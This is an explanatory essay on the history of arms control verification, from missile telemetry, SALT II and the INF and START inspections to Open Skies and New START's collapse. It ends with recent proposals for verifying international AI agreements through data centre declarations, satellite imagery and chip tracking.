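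Eavesdropping analysts receive many unlabeled streams of numbers and have to work out what each one measures. For example, a stream that falls to zero just as a stage burns out is probably engine pressure. Once analysts have identified the acceleration and fuel flow, they can use basic physics to estimate the missile's weight.

Suppose a missile's last stage burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second for 100 seconds, with constant thrust. Acceleration equals thrust divided by mass, so if acceleration triples during the burn, the missile's mass must fall by two-thirds. Since it burned 10,000 kilograms of fuel, it must have gone from 15,000 kilograms to 5,000. If analysts estimate that the empty stage weighs 1,500 kilograms, about 3,500 remain for the warheads and the equipment that releases them. This is roughly the missile's throw-weight, which limits the number and size of its warheads. Later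 readings may show the small changes in motion as the missile releases each warhead.

None of this mattered much for counting silos, but SALT II limited the missiles themselves. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM, and an existing missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5%. The treaty also defined a heavy ICBM by its launch-weight and throw-weight. Satellites could photograph silos and sometimes missiles, but they could not measure a missile's weight. Measuring its dimensions also took time. The Soviets first tested the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, in April 1973, and McCrory said that American analysts could not work out its volume with any precision until later.

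Intercepting telemetry depended on geography. Radio signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile near the ground from a distant receiver. The CIA had two listening stations in northern Iran, the better placed roughly 1,000 kilometres from the main Soviet test range at Tyuratam. At that distance a missile must climb about 80 kilometres before it comes into view, or less if the station is on a mountain. The United States lost both stations in early 1979, after the Iranian revolution, just as it was finishing the SALT II negotiations. It still had satellites that intercepted signals, and it could track missiles near the end of their flight with ships, aircraft and a large radar in Alaska, but it had lost its best view of the early part of the flight.

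### The SALT II rule on encryption

During the 1970s the Soviets began to encrypt part of their telemetry. They could also record readings on board and drop the tape in a capsule. The United States objected that this hid information it needed to verify the treaty. The Soviets maintained that much of the data was unrelated to any treaty limit. Both could be right, since missile engineers might also want to hide the performance of a new guidance system, which SALT II did not restrict.

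Article XV of SALT II repeated the 1972 promises about NTM and concealment, and a common understanding attached to it dealt with telemetry. Each side could transmit test data however it liked, including in code, but could not deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Encrypting a reading that the other side needed to estimate throw-weight was therefore illegal, while encrypting a warhead's temperature probably was not.

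Applying this rule required showing that a particular piece of encryption impeded verification. A missile might send 50 streams of data and encrypt 30. If the Americans complained that they could no longer estimate throw-weight, they would reveal that their radars and satellites could not do it without those streams. If they named the streams they needed, Soviet engineers would learn which ones American analysts had identified and how they used them. If they said nothing, the encryption would continue. A more basic difficulty was that analysts who could not read a stream might not know whether it contained fuel flow or temperature.

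Before the dispute became public, Graybeal told the senators that talks about telemetry would be among the most delicate the commission faced, because the Americans might start down a "slippery slope" and reveal what they knew and which channels they needed. He also thought that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating. He therefore approved of the vague wording, and he thought suspicious encryption would be easier to challenge under a general rule than under a list of protected channels. A list would certainly have revealed a good deal, but without one neither side could prove its case.

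By several accounts, Soviet officials asked the Americans to specify which data they were missing, and the Americans refused. The Senate Intelligence Committee had predicted that under SALT II the Soviets would continue nearly all their concealment practices and perhaps add new ones, though it also called the commission a valuable forum for resolving such questions.

Telemetry then became part of a dispute over a new Soviet missile, the SS-25. Washington said it was a second new type, which the treaty forbade. Moscow said it was a permitted update of the older SS-13. The answer depended partly on whether throw-weight had grown by more than 5%, which encryption made difficult to determine. The Senate had never ratified SALT II, though both governments had said they would respect its limits. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan abandoned those limits, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation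 lists the SS-25 and encrypted telemetry among the violations he cited. The START treaty of 1991 avoided the problem by banning most encryption of test telemetry and requiring each side to hand over its recordings.

The commission might have done better in a friendlier period. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, writes that the first Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission's role and that accusations of Soviet cheating in the press made useful talks harder. Buchheim had warned in 1979 that, in his experience, Soviet officials would tolerate the word "cheating" in a private meeting but took it badly in public.

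### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American analysts identified a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Such radars steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. The ABM Treaty restricted them because they took years to build, and a country that already had them could add interceptor missiles fairly quickly to create a nationwide missile defence. The treaty therefore required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they would be less useful for directing a defence of the interior.

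*National Security Decision Directive 313*, the American instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, set out the evidence. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced northeast across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, where it would fill a large gap in the country's warning network. It also resembled radars that the Soviets had described as early-warning radars.

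The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. The Americans pointed out that the tilt of its face suited it better to watching the horizon, where missiles would appear, than to tracking satellites overhead. The Soviets suggested that the beam's electrical axis would point in a different direction from the face. The Americans answered that this did not change what the radar did best. The radar could not follow spacecraft launched from existing Soviet ranges as they entered orbit, and other Soviet radars were better placed to track satellites.

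Moscow also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Washington told its delegates to reject any trade between these and Krasnoyarsk. It wanted the Soviets to demolish the Krasnoyarsk buildings and blow up the foundations, since removing only the equipment would let them put it back later. Reagan had already raised Soviet violations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at the Geneva and Reykjavik summits, and was still dissatisfied, according to *National Security Decision Directive 260* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

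In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the ABM Treaty. Soviet planners seem to have had a less sinister motive than Washington feared. By most accounts they chose Krasnoyarsk because a permitted site in the far north would have cost much more.

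Satellite monitoring worked here because the radar was huge and immobile, and its location and orientation revealed much of its purpose. But American analysts spotted it only some time after construction had begun, and more than six years passed between its discovery and the Soviet admission. Neither the photographs nor the commission could make the Soviets tear it down. The Soviets gave way after Gorbachev decided he wanted better relations and further arms agreements.

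### Secret operations after 1972

Both governments went on spying while they argued over concealment. In late 1971 an American submarine found a Soviet military cable on the bed of the Sea of Okhotsk, and divers attached a recorder to it. According to Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew's *Blind Man's Bluff* (1998), the Americans were looking for communications to and from the Soviet submarine base on the Kamchatka peninsula. Submarines returned for nearly a decade to collect the tapes. The tapes were months old when they reached analysts, so they gave little warning, but they could show how the fleet worked and what its commanders planned. Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, sold the secret to the Soviets in 1980, and they removed the device. By then the Americans had tapped another cable, in the Barents Sea.

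The CIA also tapped an underground cable outside Moscow that served a weapons research institute. The operation is probably the closest Cold War parallel to hacking an AI laboratory, because the target was research in progress. The tap lasted until the mid-1980s, when a former CIA officer betrayed it.

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, spied for the CIA from 1979 until his arrest in 1985. He photographed thousands of pages about the radars and weapons of Soviet fighter aircraft. Barry Royden's 2003 CIA history of the case describes how his material helped the US Air Force redesign its equipment. These aircraft were not limited by any arms treaty, and satellites could not have photographed the documents.

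The Soviet services were at least as active. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold them the keys to naval ciphers from the late 1960s until 1985, which helped them read messages to and from American ships and submarines. In 1981 and 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, passed France thousands of documents about a large Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. Much of that effort supplied Soviet factories and weapons designers and had nothing to do with checking whether the United States was keeping its promises.

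### Did protected satellites replace spies?

The best evidence that satellites replaced spies is that the United States no longer needed agents to count silos. But this change came more than a decade before the 1972 clauses first gave satellites treaty protection. In September 1961 American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, far below earlier forecasts, largely because of the first CORONA photographs.

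The non-interference clauses may have reduced Washington's need to recruit people who knew how many missiles the Soviets had. That need would have been much greater if the Soviets had blinded American satellites or covered whole missile fields. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about what Washington would have done in a situation that never arose.

Supporters of the idea could also point to Admiral Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter and had great faith in technical collection. In 1977 he cut about 800 posts from its clandestine service, but the service had grown during the Vietnam War and his predecessors had already considered reductions. That year he also temporarily halted CIA operations in Moscow because he feared further losses after the KGB caught an agent and the American officer who worked with him.

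The record better fits the view that the clauses had little or no effect on the total amount of spying. The operations described above mostly sought fleet plans, ciphers, aircraft designs and industrial technology, none of which the treaties made easier to see. Coyle of the NRO had predicted as much in 1972. But the evidence is seriously limited. Neither government has published a yearly count of its secret operations. Most known cases came to light because somebody betrayed them, and a rise in arrests, like the one in the United States in 1985, may only mean that spy-catchers had better luck. There might also have been even more spying without the treaties.

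There is also some evidence that governments used secret sources to supplement or check the legal ones. According to later press accounts, the Americans intercepted calls from Soviet leaders' car telephones in Moscow and, just before the 1972 signing, overheard a conversation about the size of a new missile. Aleksandr Ogorodnik, a Soviet diplomat, gave the CIA Foreign Ministry documents until his arrest in 1977. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official at the United Nations, wrote in his memoirs that he had informed the CIA about Soviet positions in the arms talks. Such sources could suggest Moscow's intentions, which photographs seldom could, but they were few, and most of their information concerned negotiations and policy more than compliance.

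The Soviets used agents to learn about the protected instruments. In the mid-1970s Christopher Boyce, who worked for an American satellite contractor, and his friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold them satellite secrets, reportedly including some about a satellite designed to intercept missile telemetry. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the Soviets the manual for the KH-11 for $3,000. The KH-11 was a new satellite that sent its pictures to the ground by radio. American officials believed that until then the Soviets had not realised it took photographs and had been less careful to hide things when it passed overhead.

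## 1987 to 2026: inspections, open roofs and agreed flights, and how they ended

By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had several hundred SS-20s, missiles that were launched from heavy trucks and could reach western Europe. Satellites could not count them as reliably as they could count silos. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because one photograph of a forbidden missile after the deadline is enough to show a breach. But each government still wanted to know that the other had not hidden a few missiles indoors.

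The two governments kept relying on satellites and added other ways to verify compliance. Article XII of the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) repeats the 1972 non-interference clause almost word for word. The negotiators dropped the word "deliberate" from the concealment ban, so an accuser no longer had to prove intent. But they still allowed considerable cover, including shelters, in the areas where crews normally trained with and maintained their missiles. To compensate, they gave each side the right to ask to see the other's missiles.

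### A list, and visits to check it

Each government gave the other a list of its intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, launchers and supporting buildings as of 1 November 1987, and promised to update it every six months. Missiles could be only at the listed places or in transit between them. Each transit had to end within 25 days. Within 48 hours of its end, the owner had to report where it began and ended, and the missile's location at least once every four days in between. If a satellite photographed a launcher anywhere else and no report followed, the Americans could complain without knowing how many launchers existed.

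To check the list, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. That made 185 in all, not counting the visits to check the original list and to watch the destruction of the missiles.

To inspect an SS-20 base, the Americans gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team of up to ten was coming to Moscow or Irkutsk. The team leader named the base between four and 24 hours after landing. Within an hour of that, the Soviets had to stop any missile or launcher from leaving the base, and within nine hours they had to get the team there. The inspectors then had 24 hours to search it. A cheat therefore had about an hour to drive a hidden missile out, possibly in view of a satellite.

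The negotiators also tried to limit what else the inspectors could learn, which had been Khrushchev's worry in 1955. Escorts examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival and could impound anything unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors could search inside a building or container only if it was big enough to hold a forbidden missile, a missile stage or a launcher. When they wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

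The inspectors could visit only places on the list, so a country could cheat by using a secret warehouse. The Reagan administration had first proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When Gorbachev accepted the principle, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could ask to enter American weapons factories and intelligence sites, and Washington scaled its proposal back. Satellites had to cover the unlisted places, which they could see only from outside.

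By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched.

### Opening the roofs

The Soviet Union also had a longer-range mobile missile, the SS-25, which had been at the centre of the throw-weight dispute a few years earlier and which the INF Treaty did not limit. The SS-25 looked rather like the SS-20, and Soviet crews kept it in garages with sliding roofs, so an SS-25 base was a good place to hide an SS-20.

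Article XII therefore let each side request, six times a year, a display at a base for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres. Within six hours of the request, the crews there had to open the roof of every launcher garage and drive all the missiles on launchers into the open. They had to leave the roofs open and the missiles in place until 12 hours after the request. Such a display is a cooperative measure, an agreed act that makes something easier to see, and it required no foreigners on the base.

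The hours suited satellites. If an American satellite was due over the base at 11 a.m., Washington could send its request at 3 a.m. local time, and the missiles then had to stand outside from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. In practice the obligation fell only on the Soviets, because the United States had no missiles of this kind. The obligation was limited to three years and ran out in 1991.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads, revived the idea when it came into force in December 1994. Under the text in the State Department's *START Treaty*, each side could make seven requests a year, and could ask to see bombers or missile-carrying trains instead of trucks. The other side had 12 hours to prepare the display and had to keep it in place until 18 hours after the request. Each request could cover at most 10% of the other side's road-mobile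 launchers, so even seven requests for different launchers would leave some unseen that year.

### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The SS-25 caused a second difficulty. One of its stages resembled a stage of the SS-20, and the Soviets were still assembling SS-25s at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The INF Treaty let the Americans station up to 30 inspectors there for 13 years. The Soviets could do the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah, owned by Hercules.

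The host had to fence the plant and send every vehicle big enough to carry an intermediate-range missile, or its longest stage, through a single gate with one road and one railway line. Inspectors could weigh and measure whatever came out. If it was too small or too light to hold a forbidden missile, they let it go. If the Soviets said a large vehicle carried no missile, the inspectors could look inside. If a vehicle did carry a missile, they could measure the canister and take images through its wall. Eight times a year, they could also have the end of a canister opened to measure the missile itself.

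The inspecting side could install its own scales, cameras and sensors, along with devices to authenticate the data, presumably so that nobody could fake the readings. The host promised not to interfere with this equipment. Unlike the 1972 clause, this promise covered foreign instruments on the host's own soil. The two sides still had disputes, and in March 1990 the Americans protested when Soviet officials let several missiles leave Votkinsk before the two sides had settled how to use the imaging machine.

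Permanent monitoring was feasible at Votkinsk because the banned missiles were so large. Inspectors did not have to examine papers or question engineers, and small items could pass through the gate unexamined. Monitoring a factory whose product fitted in a suitcase would have required far more intrusive rules.

### START and the missile tapes

START also replaced the SALT II rule on telemetry with one that did not require an accuser to prove that encryption impeded verification. During every test of a long-range missile, the testing side had to broadcast all its on-board measurements. It could not encrypt or jam the signals, send them on a narrow radio beam, or drop the data in capsules. Afterwards it handed over tapes of everything broadcast and, within 65 days, a description of how to decode them.

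The negotiators let each country encrypt the measurements or keep them in a capsule on up to eleven flights a year, and a flight on which it did both counted twice. This was clumsier than a rule about which readings could be kept secret, but easier to apply because the two sides only had to count flights.

START gave each side nine kinds of inspection, three kinds of exhibition, and monitoring at the factories that made mobile missiles. The most useful addition was probably the inspection of reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads. Inspectors could pick a missile and check that it carried no more of them than declared, which satellites could not do.

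Between inspections, each side had to report any change in the listed data within five days and supply a complete update every six months, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Every mobile missile also carried its own identifying number.

Much of this depended on continued consent. Under Article XIV, either country could suspend inspections, displays and most notifications by declaring an "operational dispersal", in which its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers left their bases, as they might in a crisis. The treaty set no limit on how often it could do this or for how long. The article did not allow either country to suspend its promises about satellites. During a dispersal, a government that feared a surprise attack would have had to rely on its own instruments just when it most wanted information.

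START expired in December 2009, and American monitors left Votkinsk. For the next 14 months, neither the United States nor Russia could inspect the other's missiles under a strategic arms treaty. Relations were fairly good and a successor treaty was on the way, so the gap caused little alarm.

### New START: fewer tapes, more counting

In April 2010 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, which came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side had to supply its data within 45 days and update it every six months. Each could make 18 inspections a year.

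New START's monitoring was lighter than START's. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the two countries needed less telemetry because the new treaty did not limit new types of missile. Each country shared telemetry from up to five tests a year to promote openness, whereas START had required disclosure with up to eleven exceptions a year. According to New START's telemetry annex, published by the Defense Department, a country could not encrypt telemetry from launches whose data it might share, but could use "any method of denying access" on the others.

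Monitoring also changed at the Votkinsk missile plant, where notices replaced the inspectors at the gate. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left, and another notice when it arrived. American satellites could look for it on the way.

Both governments used these rights heavily. A State Department fact sheet, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, reports that each made all 18 of its allotted inspections in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since February 2011. The treaty allowed the two countries a combined 36 inspections a year, so they made nearly every inspection allowed in its first nine years.

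Russia continued to spy even as it agreed to inspections. In June 2010, less than three months after the treaty was signed, the FBI arrested ten Russian agents who had lived in the United States under false identities or other cover. According to the FBI's court filings, Moscow had asked some of them for information about the American position in the arms talks. The Senate still approved the treaty that December, and the inspections went ahead. Moscow wanted to know what American officials were thinking, which it could not have learned from missile inspections.

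### Flights by invitation

In March 1992, members of NATO and of the former Soviet bloc revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea in a more modest form. They signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which let them fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to take photographs. The treaty came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

Each country had an annual quota of flights it had to accept. In the annex reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Portugal's quota was two, and Turkey's and Ukraine's were 12 each. During the first distribution, no country had to accept more than 75% of its quota. No state could use more than half of another's quota, so one country could fly over Spain, which had a quota of four, at most twice a year.

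The observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice before it arrived and had to finish within 96 hours of arrival. The host learned the route about 24 hours before the flight. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the host could propose changes only for safety reasons and could not close off any part of its territory for another reason, even to protect a secret base.

The Open Skies Treaty allowed four kinds of sensor: optical cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar that could make images through cloud. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* notes that the sensors had to use technology available to all members. The rules limited resolution to about 30 centimetres for the optical and video cameras, 50 centimetres for the infrared scanners and three metres for the radar. In a good photograph, an analyst could tell a tank from a truck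 but could not read a vehicle's markings.

Open Skies flights were a form of consensual access, not NTM. A state chooses the sensors on its own satellite, needs nobody's permission to use it and keeps the pictures. An Open Skies aircraft flew through another country's airspace by agreement, with sensors that the host had examined and the host's officers on board. The host could insist that the observers use an aircraft it supplied. It received a copy of the pictures, and every other member could request one. A country that turned the aircraft away broke the Open Skies Treaty, but the non-interference clauses did not apply.

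The pictures from the agreed flights added little to what American and Russian satellites already showed, but they were more useful to countries without satellites of their own. Governments could also show them to anyone, which had been the point of NASA's 1969 proposal for an open satellite. In December 2018, after Russian forces seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine to show support, which they could not have done with a secret satellite.

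### Counting the clauses

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, published it in June 2026. The ten clauses against interfering with satellites and the seven bans on concealment were all in bilateral treaties. States in bilateral treaties also did their own inspecting 95% of the time, whereas about 47% of the inspection arrangements in multilateral treaties relied on an international organisation.

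The last finding makes sense, because two countries can arrange visits to each other fairly easily, but a hundred countries would need arrangements between thousands of pairs. The finding about satellites is less secure, because at least two multilateral treaties contain clauses protecting NTM. Article XV of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, has both a non-interference clause and a concealment ban. Article IV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States and China have signed but not ratified, also forbids interference with NTM. Either the sample left these treaties out or the coding missed the clauses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore appear to be wrong to suggest that a multilateral AI treaty protecting NTM would be novel.

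The choice of sample matters. The full database has 128 agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026), and the centre's *Trust but Quantify*, by another team at the same two-day research event in April 2026, used 31 of them. The count came from a short exercise, and the centre lists the papers introducing its database as forthcoming or under review.

Even a perfect count of the clauses would show only what negotiators wrote down. The ten clauses are not independent evidence, since the Americans and Soviets largely copied the 1972 wording from one treaty to the next. For much of the Cold War they were the only countries with many reconnaissance satellites, so they had the most reason to ask for protection. The pattern may reflect who owned satellites in 1972 more than any general rule that such promises work only between two states. To learn whether the clauses worked, a researcher would have to examine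 cases of interference or concealment and compare them with cases where no clause applied.

### Why the regimes ended

Inspection rights under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, 13 years after the treaty came into force. The missile ban was permanent, but from then on each side had to check compliance using its own intelligence.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American officials said that Russia had flown it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed test launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher for cruise missiles not meant for use on land, such as those built for ships. Neither test looked like a violation on its own. Together they were a violation because both used the same missile, and Washington gave few public details of how it knew this.

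Russia denied the charge and complained in turn about American missile-defence launchers in Europe. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project on Russia, Moscow said the launchers could fire cruise missiles, and Washington replied that they would need different software, among other changes. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés the 9M729's launcher and canister and claimed the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. American officials dismissed the display because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it.

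According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian noncompliance. Both countries suspended it on 2 February 2019, and it lapsed six months later.

American intelligence detected what it considered a breach, and NATO allies eventually agreed, so detection was not the main failure. But, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar, nobody could make Moscow give up the missile. The United States also had a growing interest in leaving, because China was not a party. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had joined. Congress had already authorised $58 million to develop a new road-mobile missile. It is hard to know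 whether Washington would have stayed if Russia had complied.

Open Skies ended after a series of smaller quarrels. The Moscow Times (2020) reported American complaints that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia also refused flights close to its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska. American officers also began to raise concerns like Khrushchev's. In 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia's new digital cameras would give it valuable intelligence about American bases, ports and other infrastructure.

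The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images taken over Russia to Washington, failed to get satisfactory assurances, and left in December 2021. Both countries could do without the flights because they had access to satellites at least as good as the aircraft, and commercial companies were selling images with a resolution of 25 centimetres. Many European members could not replace the flights so easily, but the treaty had never depended on their satellites, and their wish to keep it carried little weight in Washington or Moscow.

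New START lasted longer. In March 2020 the two countries paused inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and in August 2022 it refused to let inspectors return, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its own teams to travel.

In January 2023 the State Department declared this a violation, the first time it had accused Russia of breaking New START, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American officials could no longer precisely verify the number of deployed Russian warheads. They still thought that the number was probably below the 1,550 ceiling at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had been too small to matter militarily. Satellites still gave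 them a reasonable idea of the launchers, but without inspectors they largely had to infer the number of warheads.

The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, partly because, he said, the West wanted Russia defeated in Ukraine. Russia said it would respect the treaty's limits, but by March it had stopped sending notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The United States stopped sending most of its notifications that June, although The Washington Times (2023) reported that it would still give notice of missile launches. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Washington never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

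Russia withdrew its consent to New START's inspections over the war in Ukraine, and neither government then wanted a successor treaty enough to negotiate one in time. The treaty did not end because inspectors had caught cheating or satellites had missed it. The inspections depended on a political relationship that had collapsed. A breach mattered most in the INF case, and distrust was present in all three, but changed interests best explain why neither side tried harder to repair the treaties.

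New START's non-interference clause ended with the treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 still contains a similar clause, but it protects only the instruments that check the size of underground nuclear tests. The United States and Russia still photograph each other's missile bases by satellite, but, as before 1972, no strategic arms treaty bars either country from interfering with the other's satellites.

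## 2023 to 2026: declaring computing power

While New START was breaking down, researchers began to ask whether AI data centres could play the role that missile silos had in the 1972 agreements. Silos suited those agreements because they were immobile and took so long to build that satellites could hardly miss them. The data centres that train the most capable AI models are also large, immobile and slow to build. If each government declared the location and contents of its data centres to the other, the other could check much of this by satellite and would have one less reason to break into computer networks.

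Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expected some resistance to revealing where data centres are, but pointed out that nearly every state has disclosed its nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He also found that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, though some violations may have gone unnoticed.

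Some of the weaker verification systems failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors at first concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Compute declarations have the same weakness. Inspectors can fairly easily check that a listed data centre is roughly what its owner claims, but would find it hard to locate one that the owner left off the list.

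### What a government would declare

Proposals differ, but a useful declaration would have to cover data centres, their chips and power supply, and the large training runs they host. It would list each site's location, owner and main users. It would also report the size of each training run to the other government, ideally before the run began.

The power figure helps check the chip figure. Suppose a government declares 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a site whose cooling equipment can handle 200 megawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so 50,000 of them need about 75 megawatts. The rival would ask what the other 125 megawatts are for. The spare capacity might be innocent, since companies often install cooling before all the chips arrive.

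Power figures alone would be misleading because some chips do much more work per watt than others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts but more computing capacity. The gap between power and computing capacity is greater for Chinese sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. A rival who knew only the power figures would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of about two and a half.

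Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, went further and argued for tracking the chips more than the buildings. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. A developer could split a training run among several sites that each looked too small to matter, but advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. Inspectors could start with existing technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to detect any removals.

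*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), distinguished checking that declared work is what its owner claims from showing that there is no undeclared work, either on hidden chips or in the idle time of chips the rival already knows about. A declaration helps mainly with the first task. For the second, it gives the rival a total to compare with other evidence.

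### Checking the list from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect an unauthorised data centre or training run. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two rely on chips that report their own location or use.

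Wasil and colleagues call the first five "national technical means", which stretches the term well beyond its Cold War use. Whistleblowers are human sources, and the paper mentions that analysts might obtain electricity grid data through espionage. A promise like that of 1972 would protect satellites, but not someone who passed on a company's secrets or broke into a power company's network. The paper does suggest that a START-style agreement could protect satellite observation from interference and add data exchanges.

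Satellites are good at exposing false claims about construction. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of a new site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from 3 April, in which builders had not yet finished the foundations. The steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. (Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".)

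A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, more closely resembled treaty verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The dispute had the main parts of an arms control case: a written limit, a count from above, a complaint and a second count. But local residents could complain to American officials who had power over xAI, while a foreign government would have no such officials to turn to.

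Analysts can also estimate when a building starts operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are moving because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour rose from the towers. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI then raised its estimate for the whole site from 19,000 H100-equivalents to 41,000, and roughly doubled the new figure in August, when another building started up. It also used company disclosures and, for its forecasts, a local government notice. A government that wanted to hide a site would not publish such a notice.

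Infrared images may show activity more directly, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can pick out details 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists thinks heat from data centre roofs and chillers would probably be visible at that resolution, but it lists this as a subject for future research. Wasil and colleagues consider the heat difficult to mask, but suggest a country might do so by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

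Electricity records would show how heavily a site is used. Epoch AI estimates that the average power use of large AI data centres is 60–80% of their capacity, because chips sometimes stand idle or need maintenance. Economists have similarly used energy consumption to question China's reported economic growth. Wasil and colleagues warn that estimating computation from energy use is imprecise and may catch only large violations. A country could also put a data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would be harder to notice.

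Governments could check each other's declared totals against chip sales. If one declared far fewer chips than it had bought or made, the other would have a reason to ask where the rest were. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But the estimate relies on financial reports and analysts' guesses, and an error of 5% would be 750,000 H100-equivalents, enough for seven data centres of 100,000 each. Customs records cover only chips that cross a border, so they would miss the Huawei chips used at Horinger.

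The open evidence also covers the United States better than China. American local governments publish many building and air-quality permits, which Epoch AI uses heavily. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes this to what outsiders can verify from open sources. Soviet planners had a similar advantage in 1955, when they could read about American bases in the newspapers. Washington would therefore learn more from declarations than Beijing would.

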